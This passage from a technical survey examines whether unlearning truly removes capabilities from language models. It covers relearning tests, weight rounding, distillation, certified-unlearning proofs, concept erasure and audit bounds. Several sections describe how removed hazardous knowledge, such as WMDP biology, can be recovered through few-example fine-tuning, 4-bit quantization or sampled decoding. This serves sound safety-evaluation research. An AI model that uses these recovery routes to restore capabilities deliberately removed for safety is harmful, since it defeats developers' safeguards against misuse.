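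In a closely monitored run that applied RMU to all 36 layers, the model's score started at 93.9% and declined slowly for more than 360 training steps. It then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six steps, as $L$ rose from 0.52 to 0.88. A developer who wants to stop at a chosen level of loss has almost no margin in such a run. With RepNoise, another method, which pushes activations towards random noise, the score fell sharply within a single step in all eight runs. Later RepNoise checkpoints lowered the pass rate in Bash by more than 0.20, twice the permitted damage.

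The probability that a model assigns to correct Perl did not reliably track these losses. Just after the RepNoise runs crossed a fixed log-probability threshold, they had lost 76 to 93% of their working Perl, while NPO runs past the same threshold had lost only 8 to 15%. A tester who checked only token probabilities could therefore badly misjudge how much of the capability a model still shows.

Proud and Fram then compared edits to different sets of layers, with five runs for each set. They called an edit clean if it removed at least 56% of Perl performance while Python, Bash and general text stayed within their limits and the outputs were not cut short. Edits to one layer were clean in all five runs, but each larger set of layers gave at most two clean runs. For facts about film directors, every set gave at least two clean runs, which suggests that Perl is harder to separate from related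 abilities than isolated facts are.

The choice of layers and the strength of the edit changed along with the number of layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that number. For Perl, the researchers also picked the stopping points afterwards from saved checkpoints. In pilot runs, programs that failed after a single-layer edit still looked like Perl, while edits to more layers often led to empty or truncated output. Part of the sudden collapse may therefore be a failure to write programs at all.

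None of the clean edits lasted. After fine-tuning on eight examples, all five single-layer models regained at least half of what they had lost. A model that starts at 93.9% and loses 56% of that falls to about 41%, and regaining half the loss brings it back to about 68%.

Eight programs could hardly teach a model a programming language, so a large part of the capability had almost certainly survived. How much survived is less certain, because Perl resembles Bash and other languages that the model kept. Proud and Fram also had no version of Qwen3-8B that had never seen Perl, so they could not compare how much such a model would learn from eight examples.

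Stopping a broader edit in time did not work either. Five new all-layer runs were monitored so that they could be stopped at the target, but three damaged Bash before reaching it. Five more runs included Bash in the retain set, and all five still damaged Bash before reaching the target.

### Rounding the weights

Developers commonly train in 32-bit numbers and release the weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Rounding to this format can cancel a small change to a weight. If the original weight $w_0$ is already a bf16 number and training moves it away from zero by $\Delta w$, it returns to its old value whenever

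$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8}.$$

Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 0.0123, for example, are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.00003. In general, rounding to bf16 removes changes below roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight.

Gentle unlearning may consist largely of such changes. In the first Perl runs of Proud and Fram, which used gradient ascent and a variant of NPO, the probability of correct Perl fell 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit models they came from. This result comes from one random seed, and a follow-up with four methods was inconclusive. The first result is still reason enough to test the weights that people will run.

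Many users round to four bits to save memory. This leaves only 16 possible levels and can undo larger changes. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of this rounding on knowledge of the books in the MUSE benchmark and on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

| Method and test | Forget score, full precision | Forget score, 4-bit | Retain score, full precision | Retain score, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
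| NPO, MUSE Books | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU, MUSE Books | 24.4 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 25.8 |
| NPO, WMDP | 28 | 28 | 46 | 46 |
| RMU, WMDP | 27 | 26 | 60 | 56 |

After rounding, knowledge came back only for NPO on the books, presumably because the unlearning had moved many weights by less than the gap between rounded values. For RMU on the books, the forget score fell further, but the retain score fell by more than half, so the drops look like general damage.

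Rounding can also hide a recovery. Proud and Fram retrained a Perl-unlearned model in 32-bit numbers under 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples, and scored the results in both precisions on 75 problems. They calculated the share of the recovery that disappeared in 16 bits:

$$\Lambda = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in 16-bit}}{\text{gain in 32-bit}}$$

With the fewest examples and the lowest learning rate, rounding removed 82% of the recovery, although the confidence interval runs from 51 to 107%. At learning rates at least ten times higher, nearly all of the recovery survived rounding wherever there was enough to measure, so rounding is no defence. A tester who retrained with few examples at a low learning rate and scored only the rounded model could wrongly conclude that the capability had not returned. Since anyone who holds the weights can choose the precision, a careful test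 would start from the released weights, retrain in 32 bits and score the model before and after rounding.

### Which data brings the capability back?

Retraining can restore a capability without using the forgotten material. Doshi and Stickland trained unlearned models on ordinary web text, and biology accuracy in the two Llama models rose to 71.3% and 69.5%, compared with 69.6% before unlearning.

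*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compares kinds and amounts of retraining data, using the Yi-6B model that demonstrations did not help. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. The table gives accuracy on the forget set after retraining, with the amount of retraining data as a percentage of that set's size. The original model scored 78.9%.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
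|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Retraining on a tenth of the forget set restores 85% of the lost accuracy, while retraining on the same amount of unrelated text restores almost none. With more data, retraining on unrelated text also restores most of the accuracy.

The model had lost its general ability to predict text, and the return to 65.7% shows that gradient ascent had not destroyed that ability. It does not show how much the model retained of the specific abstracts and programs. A model trained without them would presumably still predict much of their wording, and the experiment has no such model for comparison.

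The paper calls forgetting reversible if retraining nearly restores the original score on the forget set, and catastrophic if performance on retained data collapses as well. When the researchers unlearned Yi-6B by gradient ascent at their highest learning rate, retraining on the whole forget set raised accuracy to only 2.1%. Accuracy on retained text was then 1.8%, so the model was broken. Failure to recover can count as evidence of removal only if the model still works otherwise.

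One method, which concentrates its updates on influential weights, came closer to the goal. It lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. The paper calls this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but the retraining used none of the forgotten material. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. With this method, accuracy on retained text also fell by 14 points.

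The kind of retraining can also change which method looks best. Fan and colleagues retrained models on forget-set text and, separately, on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Retraining on forget-set text restored more of the hazardous knowledge overall. NPO resisted this retraining better than RMU, but RMU resisted the unrelated retraining better when tested on multiple-choice questions.

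### Slower recovery with LOCUS

Some methods aim to make recovery slower. LOCUS, introduced in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, looks for the parts of a model that a capability depends on. It swaps activations between matched hazardous and harmless prompts and selects the parts where the swap most affects the score for the right answer. Within these parts, it finds the directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, removes the portion that does not overlap with directions used for other tasks, and applies further unlearning there.

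The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 100 examples from the biology portion of WMDP, training only a small set of added weights. The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% before unlearning, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Method | Unlearned | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
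| Activation-based baseline | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

After 25 steps, the LOCUS model had regained 25% of what it had lost, compared with 85% for gradient ascent. By 100 steps it had regained 76% and was still improving. LOCUS therefore delays recovery under this test but doesn't prevent it. The model also scored well above guessing at the start, so some of the knowledge was still accessible after unlearning.

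LOCUS looked more effective when tested with linear probes. Probe accuracy on biology questions fell to about 31.5% in the middle layers that LOCUS edited, while it stayed near 68% after the other methods. Retraining still brought much of the knowledge back, as it did for RMU in the previous section's calibration study, where probes also recovered little.

These curves can't show how much LOCUS removed, because the study has no comparison model that never learned the biology. If such a model also reached 58% after the same 100 steps, the examples themselves would explain the LOCUS result, but if it reached only 42%, most of the recovery would have to come from something LOCUS left behind.

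### Reading a relearning curve

A relearning curve therefore needs a second curve beside it, from a matched reference given the same retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the contrast for harmless data: fine-tuning a model retrained without the forget set should not recover the target, while an unlearned model tends to recover it. With data that teaches the target directly, both models improve, and the difference between them matters. Let $S_U(b)$ and $S_R(b)$ be the best scores that the unlearned model and the reference reach on new test items with retraining budget $b$. The unlearned model's advantage is

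$$A(b) = S_U(b) - S_R(b).$$

A clearly positive value means that unlearning left something useful behind. Small budgets are the most informative, because with enough training both models learn the task and $A(b)$ shrinks to zero. Each model should get its own best learning rate, or the comparison may reflect a poor choice of settings.

Without the reference, a tester can mistake what the recovery procedure adds for what the model kept. Proud and Fram reset the input vectors of 140 tokens that name people, places and other entities in a 67-million-parameter model, and its recall of related facts fell to 0.06. They then fitted a map between the coordinates of this model and another trained model, and used it to copy in the other model's vectors for those tokens. Recall rose to 0.82, a nearly complete recovery, but most of the recovered knowledge may have come with the copied vectors. Copying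 in vectors also raised the recall of a reference model, trained on text without those entities, from 0.03 to 0.60.

A small or negative advantage is harder to interpret. As the previous section described, unlearning can make correct answers less likely than they are in a model never taught the task. The unlearned model may therefore start retraining behind the reference and overtake it later, so it is safer to compare the two over the whole retraining curve than at a single point.

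A model may also relearn slowly because the edit has made it hard to train on anything. This matters more when developers optimise for slow relearning, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes, using the delay to measure the risk that forgotten data returns. A simple check is to teach the model something new. Proud and Fram did this with models in which they had edited selected internal features linked to a concept. The edited models learned five of eight invented facts, against six of eight for the unedited model, so they had not completely lost the ability to learn.

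The same experiment shows why a random control is useful. The edited models resisted recovery better than RMU models, but so did several models with edits to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than the choice of features.

The recovery attempt also has to be strong enough. In another experiment, Proud and Fram skipped the recovery test because their attempts restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had removed from the same model. If the new method had resisted these attempts, the researchers could not have known whether it was robust or the attempts were weak. Even when an attempt known to be strong enough fails, the result applies only to the budgets and question formats tested.

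### Distillation into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues, who ran the Korean experiment described in the first section, are among the few to compare relearning curves with those of a true never-taught model. In that experiment, imitating the never-taught model's outputs was not enough when the imitator started from weights already trained on Korean. They next tested whether ordinary unlearning would last if they transferred the result into fresh weights.

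They again tried to remove Korean from a bilingual model, and multiplication and division from a model that should keep addition and subtraction. They used three unlearning methods: gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on retained data, RMU, and a method that pushes the model's predictions on forget data towards uniform probabilities. They then used distillation, training a new model from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it has no obvious way to pick up a capability that no longer affects them.

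Finally, they retrained every model on the forgotten material, as in the earlier experiment. Models that had only gone through unlearning recovered the capability quickly, while the distilled models recovered it much more slowly. In some cases, the distilled models' curves came close to those of a model trained on data filtered to exclude the capability.

The transfer worked less well for RMU in arithmetic. Before distillation, the RMU model still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the uniform-probability method, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80%. Distillation seems to preserve the faults of the earlier unlearning as well as its successes.

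Training a model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version in which they damage the unlearned weights $\theta$ and then repair them by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). They scored the repaired model's resistance to relearning on a scale from the model that had only gone through unlearning, at 0, to the model trained on filtered data, at 1. Resistance grew with $\alpha$, and so did the cost of the repair. Korean showed a noticeable benefit at $\alpha = 0.2$, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest, the method matched the filtered model's resistance with 60 to 80% of the computation of full retraining, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

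The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model the researchers had not trained themselves. They used the method that needs less compute and tested hazardous biology and computer security. Relearning slowed in every setting, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. They also had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so they could not measure how close the result came to removal.

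## What do mathematical guarantees of unlearning cover?

A mathematical guarantee can cover every attempt to recover a capability, including ones that nobody has thought of, whereas a recovery test covers only the attempts that testers make. So far, researchers have proved guarantees about either the influence of a listed set of training records or what a simple classifier can read from a model's activations. Neither kind establishes by itself that a capability is gone, and guarantees about training records require a great deal of computation for models with billions of weights.

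### Exact and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning, as the first section defined it, matches retraining without the forget set, while certified unlearning allows a limited difference. Let $\theta_U$ be the weights that an unlearning procedure produces and $\theta_R$ the weights from a reference procedure that never uses the forget set. Both are random. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $O$ of possible weights,

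$$\Pr[\theta_U \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_R \in O] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\theta_R \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_U \in O] + \delta .$$

The form of these guarantees comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) lists Guo and colleagues (2020) among the first to apply it to unlearning.

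Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, so that $e^\varepsilon \approx 2.72$. If 1% of reference models would output a deleted address, at most about 2.72% of unlearned models may do so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 1.11%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, $e^\varepsilon$ exceeds 22,000, so the inequality no longer restricts a 1% event. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains that adding $\delta$ allows the stricter inequality, which omits it, to fail for certain improbable events.

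The set $O$ can be defined in any way, so it could contain the weights of every model that can translate into French after retraining on eight examples. Hsu and colleagues note that the guarantee survives any further processing of the model, so it covers every question format, probe and relearning attempt described so far. *SoK* also derives a limit on how much a model can recover when its weights change by a limited amount, and extends this limit to certified models.

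The inequality compares probabilities over many possible models, so one unlearned model and one retrained model can still behave differently. Hsu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by slightly altering the images to be forgotten. For more than 7% of these images, unlearned models recognised altered versions more reliably than retrained models did. Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near a given input is unavoidable, but their proof relies on the strong assumption that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. Two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree on some inputs, so disagreement alone is weak evidence that the data still influences the unlearned model.

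A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the model performs well. For example, an unlearning procedure that replaces the weights with random numbers meets the definition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ if the reference procedure does the same.

### Shards, Newton steps and private training

The simplest way to achieve exact unlearning is to reduce the compute needed for retraining. In a scheme called SISA, a developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. The developer adds each shard to training one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint after each slice. To delete a record, the developer returns the model trained on that record's shard to the checkpoint before the record's slice, then retrains it from there without the record.

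With 20 shards, deleting one record requires repeating at most a twentieth of the original training. But if 100 records lie in random shards, each shard has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one of them, so the developer probably has to retrain every model. According to *DP2Unlearning* (2025), adding shards reduces the work needed for deletion, but the system takes more resources to train and run and becomes less accurate. The paper describes the scheme as impractical for large language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds that a developer cannot introduce shards or checkpoints after training.

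A Newton step estimates the weights that retraining on only the retained data would produce. If $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on that data, the step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - H^{-1}g$. In the earlier one-weight example, A's loss is lowest at 1 and B's at −1, and their sum is lowest at 0. At 0, B's loss has a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, so the Newton step for deleting A moves the weight to −1, exactly where training on B alone would end.

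The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. Otherwise an error remains, and the developer adds random noise to hide it. The method that *Beyond Uniform Deletion* describes sets the noise from an upper bound on the gradient that remains after the update. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns models trained across many devices, instead bounds the distance $\Delta$ from the retrained weights:

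$$\Delta = \frac{2ML^2m^2}{\lambda^3n^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of records to delete out of $n$, $M$ and $L$ limit how sharply the loss can change, $\lambda$ is the loss's minimum curvature, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise is about 4.8 times the distance bound. Deleting twice as many records requires four times as much noise, and a minimum curvature ten times smaller requires a thousand times as much. The bound does not apply when the loss has directions with zero or negative curvature, as a neural network's loss usually does.

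A developer can also add noise throughout the original training so that no single record has much influence on the model. *DP2Unlearning* does this for language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists lost performance as the method's main drawback, especially for models trained on large and diverse text. The required noise also grows at least in proportion to the number of records the developer may later have to delete, so the method is a poor fit for removing a capability learned from millions of records.

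### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a method that needs no assumption about the curvature of the loss. It starts by clipping the original weights $\hat\theta$: if the weight vector is longer than $C_0$, the method shrinks it to that length. It then fine-tunes on the retained data only, clips each gradient $g_t$ to length $C_1$, and adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_{t+1}$ to every weight:

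$$\theta_0 = \mathrm{clip}_{C_0}(\hat\theta), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\big(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) + \xi_{t+1}$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ now sets the weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. After $T$ noisy steps, ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data repairs the model.

To see why this works without weight decay, imagine running the procedure once from the original model and once from a retrained one. After clipping, the two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart. Each step can separate the runs by at most another $2\gamma C_1$, because both gradients are clipped. The noise therefore has to hide a total difference of $2(C_0 + \gamma C_1T)$, which the proof spreads over $T$ steps. The privacy cost of hiding a shift $a$ with noise $\sigma$ is proportional to $a^2/\sigma^2$. Adding up the cost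 of all the steps leads to the theorem, which guarantees $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2 .$$

The theorem requires $\varepsilon < 3\ln(1/\delta)$. It allows any loss and any original training algorithm, but the noisy steps must use plain stochastic gradient descent, without the running averages that AdamW keeps. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, not with the retrained model itself.

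The noise per step is lowest at $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$. For example, with $C_0 = 20$, $C_1 = 10$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, the best choice is 200 steps with $\sigma \approx 29$. Adding all the noise in one step would require $\sigma \approx 194$, but the total variance over 200 steps is about four times that of the single step. Spreading out the noise still helps because the model can recover from some of the damage between steps, and because weight decay, which this example leaves out, shrinks both the old weights and the earlier noise.

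Koloskova and colleagues tested unlearning a random 10% of the data in networks with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 weights for CIFAR-10. In one CIFAR-10 run, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning the model was more accurate than one being retrained from scratch. Unlearning took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining took 18 and 30.

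They also placed a small trainable network on top of ResNet-18, an image model pretrained on public data, and unlearned only the small network. The certificate covers the whole model because the pretrained part had never seen the forget set. The method needed 32 passes instead of 34 to reach 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training with differential privacy never exceeded 20% there, even with the much weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$.

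### Noise in every weight

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, show that changing the number of steps cannot make this noise arbitrarily small. The proof tracks the privacy loss in another form, $\varepsilon_q$, which converts to the usual one through $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_q + \ln(1/\delta)/(q-1)$ for a number $q > 1$. When $\lambda C_0 < C_1$, any noise level that the proof can certify must satisfy

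$$\sigma^2 \ge \gamma(2-\gamma\lambda)\,\frac{2q}{\varepsilon_q}\Big(2 - \frac{\lambda C_0}{C_1}\Big)C_0C_1 .$$

In the example above, the best choice of $q$ gives $\sigma \ge 27.7$, so the 200-step schedule was already close to the minimum. With stronger weight decay, the bound is different but also above zero. Dolgova and Stich stress that the limit comes from this proof technique and that another method might need less noise.

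The damage grows with the size of the model. Noise of size $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, while the clipped gradient is never longer than $C_1$. $\sqrt d$ is about 141 for 20,000 weights and about 89,000 for eight billion. When Dolgova and Stich applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of fine-tuning.

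One remedy is to divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. This leaves $\sigma$ unchanged but disturbs fewer weights at each step, so fine-tuning recovers more of the accuracy.

### A guarantee for every starting point

Clipping to $C_0$ causes another problem, because it makes the guarantee hold for any two starting points, including a trained model and a random one. Dolgova and Stich prove that if the trained start $\hat\theta$ fails to reach some accuracy with a certain probability, a random start $\theta_{\text{rand}}$ satisfies

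$$\Pr[\theta_{\text{rand}}\text{ fails}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\hat\theta\text{ fails}] + 2\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, if unlearning from the trained weights fails to give a good model 5% of the time, the same procedure started from random weights fails at most 13.6% of the time after the same number of steps. So if unlearning reliably gave a good model much faster than retraining, running it from random weights would be a faster way to retrain.

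This casts doubt on whether the trained weights produce the speedup that Koloskova and colleagues report. If the certificate holds, those weights can have contributed little, and starting from random weights should give most of the same speedup. Their main experiments do not include a random start as a control.

Dolgova and Stich therefore replace $C_0$ with half the distance they expect between the original and retrained models. With this change and the blocks, they deleted one class from CIFAR-10 in 0.85 minutes instead of 46. Test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining.

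However, the certificate now depends on a distance estimated from ten pairs of training runs. If a quarter of all pairs were further apart than the estimate, ten sampled pairs would still all fall below it 5.6% of the time, so ten pairs are far too few to support a failure probability near $\delta = 0.00001$. For a large language model, measuring even one pair would require training the reference model that unlearning is supposed to replace.

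### Proofs that ignore the training algorithm

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves a more general result about unlearning methods whose guarantee holds for every training algorithm at once. Let $A$ be any training algorithm, $S$ a dataset, $D$ a set of records to delete, and $x_*$ a marker record that is not in $S$. A second algorithm, $B$, trains exactly like $A$ unless the data contains $x_*$, in which case it returns a model with every weight at zero.

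Suppose $B$ trains on $S$, and the unlearning method then deletes $D$. The guarantee requires the result to be nearly indistinguishable from a reference that depends only on the remaining data, $S \setminus D$. Next, suppose $B$ trains on $S$ plus the marker, and the method deletes both $D$ and the marker. The remaining data is the same, so the reference is the same too. If $U$ stands for the unlearning method and $\bot$ for the blank model, then

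$$U(A(S),\,S,\,D) \;\approx\; U(\bot,\; S\cup\{x_*\},\; D\cup\{x_*\}) .$$

The method must produce nearly the same result whether it starts from the trained model or from a blank one. It can still train a good model on the retained data, but the original weights barely help. The two comparisons together double the original $\varepsilon$, so for $\varepsilon = 1$ the probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 7.4.

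A proof that makes real use of the trained weights must therefore rely on facts about how the developer produced them. Gunn describes methods whose proofs ignore the training algorithm as "essentially re-training in disguise". Dolgova and Stich's distance estimate is one way to include such facts, because it depends on the training procedure.

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data or procedure. Outsiders therefore cannot check the facts that a proof of unlearning needs to offer any advantage over retraining, and they cannot retrain the model without the data. They can still edit the model and test it, but they cannot currently prove that the edit removed the influence of particular records.

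*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) uses knowledge of the training algorithm to prove a guarantee. Gradient descent on certain simple networks tends towards weights that satisfy a known set of equations. The paper proves that one gradient ascent step of the right size moves the weights close to a solution of the equations for the retained data. The proof covers linear models and two-layer networks, and it requires training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which sentences in the same language are unlikely to be. A retrained model must also come close to satisfying these equations, but in a two-layer network they can have several solutions, so the unlearned model may be near a different solution from the retrained one.

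A developer who controls training could instead predict what a retrained model would do. Gunn's main contribution is a method that stores extra information during training and later uses it to estimate any chosen measurement, such as a test score, for a model trained without certain records. In principle, this could supply the matched reference's score without training the reference. The method assumes that the measurement responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and its error bound can grow with the number of deletions. Gunn tested it on a very small model trained on names, predicting what the model's loss on "max" would have been if the 18 names containing an "x" had been left out of training. That is a far smaller test than removing all the French from a web-scale corpus.

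### The largest language model

Pythia 2.8B appears to be the largest language model on which anyone has demonstrated guaranteed deletion. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) did this without adding noise, by recording a fine-tuning run in enough detail to repeat it exactly. The log holds the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete records, the system returns to a checkpoint saved before any of them appeared and replays the run, replacing them with blank examples that have zero weight.

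The replay removed a random 5% of 20,256 records. All 2,775,208,960 parameters of the resulting model matched those from a separate run that also gave the deleted records zero weight. The two runs shared most of their code, so an error in the shared code could have gone unnoticed. X also reports an exact match on Llama 3.2 1B after deleting 400 of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors.

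Replaying the Pythia run took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original. Such a small saving is typical when the deleted records are scattered, because with $m$ records at random positions, the expected share of the run to replay is about $m/(m+1)$, or 95% for 20 records. The guarantee covers only the recorded fine-tuning, so anything the model learned from the same material in pretraining remains.

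Exact deletion barely changed the Llama model's answers. X scored the model on each deleted question by comparing the probabilities of true and false answers. The share of questions scoring below any given cut-off changed by at most 1.5 percentage points after deletion. The model may have learned little from the deleted records, because the learning rate was very low. X did not score the model before fine-tuning, so it can't rule this out and draws no conclusion about forgetting.

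### Erasing a concept from activations

*LEACE* (2023) offers a guarantee about activations instead of training data. Suppose a tester labels English nouns by the grammatical gender of their French translations and records a model's activation $h$ for each. The paper proves that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can predict the label from $h$ with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for all convex losses, including the one testers normally use to train linear probes.

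One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, replacing every activation in a class with the class mean cannot increase a linear classifier's expected loss. If all classes have the same mean, this replacement makes the classifier give every noun the same prediction, so the original classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

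$$h' = h - W^{+}PW(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $W$ rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^+$ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the activations. Concept scrubbing extends this to a whole network by applying the formula to each layer in turn.

Erasure that makes class means equal can leave a lot of information about the class. Suppose that, after erasure, masculine nouns have the values −1 and 1 and feminine nouns have −3 and 3, all equally often. Both means are 0, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly. The rule "feminine if above 2" is right 75% of the time, which the guarantee allows because it covers convex losses, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may recover an erased concept, and that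 some linear scores can still be informative under AUROC when the means are equal.

The means may also be equal across all nouns but differ within a category such as animals or tools, so a classifier that knows the category could still use the difference. LEACE edits activations while the model runs, so anyone with the original weights can skip the edit. The guarantee is useful for testing whether a model relies on a labelled property, but the ability to translate is not such a property.

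### Certifying data or certifying a capability

A certificate that data has been unlearned can imply that a capability very likely survives. In the publisher example, suppose that 99% of models retrained without the withdrawn French–English sentence pairs still translate well. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, at most $2.72 \times 1\% + 0.001\%$, or about 2.7%, of correctly unlearned models can translate badly, so at least 97% must still translate well.

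Removing a capability also doesn't guarantee that the training data's influence is gone. Suppose one of the withdrawn sentences contains a translator's home address. If the developer trains the model to refuse all requests for French, its translation score falls to zero, but it may still complete the address when someone prompts it in English. Unlearning can even increase the forget set's influence. Kaleem's unlearned models gave the true answers unusually low probabilities, which a strict certificate would rule out.

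The two goals coincide only if the forget set contains everything that teaches the capability. In that case, let $O$ be the set of all weights that fail the recovery condition in the first section's working criterion. If 1% of models that never saw French are in $O$, at most about 2.7% of certified models are. The certificate would cover the maximum over all formats and efforts, even though nobody could calculate it.

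To use this result, a developer would have to find all the French in the training data, including stray quotations and bilingual web pages. Any French the developer missed would also be in the reference model's training data, so the unlearned model could keep whatever capability came from it and still meet the guarantee. The developer would also have to train reference models without French to get the 1% figure, and could then release one of those instead.

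## What can an audit certify about a finished model?

An auditor who receives only a finished model cannot rely on a proof about how the developer did the unlearning. The auditor can still test the model on a random sample of tasks and calculate how often it could succeed on others of the same kind. This produces a certificate with a known error rate, but the certificate does not cover kinds of test that the sample left out.

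### Three hundred failures in a row

Suppose an auditor draws $n$ questions at random from a large pool of translation questions, and the model fails every one. If its true success rate on the pool is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the model fails all 300 questions, the bound is 0.99%. A single success would raise it to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions with no successes.

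The bound holds only for the question pool, prompt wording and decoding method that the auditor used. Suppose one question in 200 has a format that always makes the model produce the French, and the model fails on the rest. Its success rate is then 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 300 questions will include none in that format, but a user who knows the format can succeed every time.

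The questions must also be independent. If the auditor tests 30 French words in ten phrasings each, a model that fails a word in one phrasing will probably fail it in the others. Counting only the 30 words raises the bound to 9.5%.

### Sampled answers

Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, but many unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. A model can appear to have forgotten an answer in such a test but still give it one time in twenty when tokens are picked at random.

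Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the bound to repeated answers to one question. They sample $n$ answers, count those that leak the forgotten information, and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks. If none of the answers leak, the limit is given by the formula above. They tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The knowledge appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit was above 10%. The true leak rates may be lower than these limits. Any answer that contained the right keyword counted as a leak, so some leaks may have been lucky guesses.

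Many tests give partial credit, which makes the bound looser. For scores between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues bound the share of answers above a chosen score by adding $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$ to the observed share, where $\alpha$ is the error rate. With $n = 1{,}024$ samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, this adds 3.8 percentage points. If the auditor instead marked each answer as a leak or not and found no leaks, the bound would be 0.29%.

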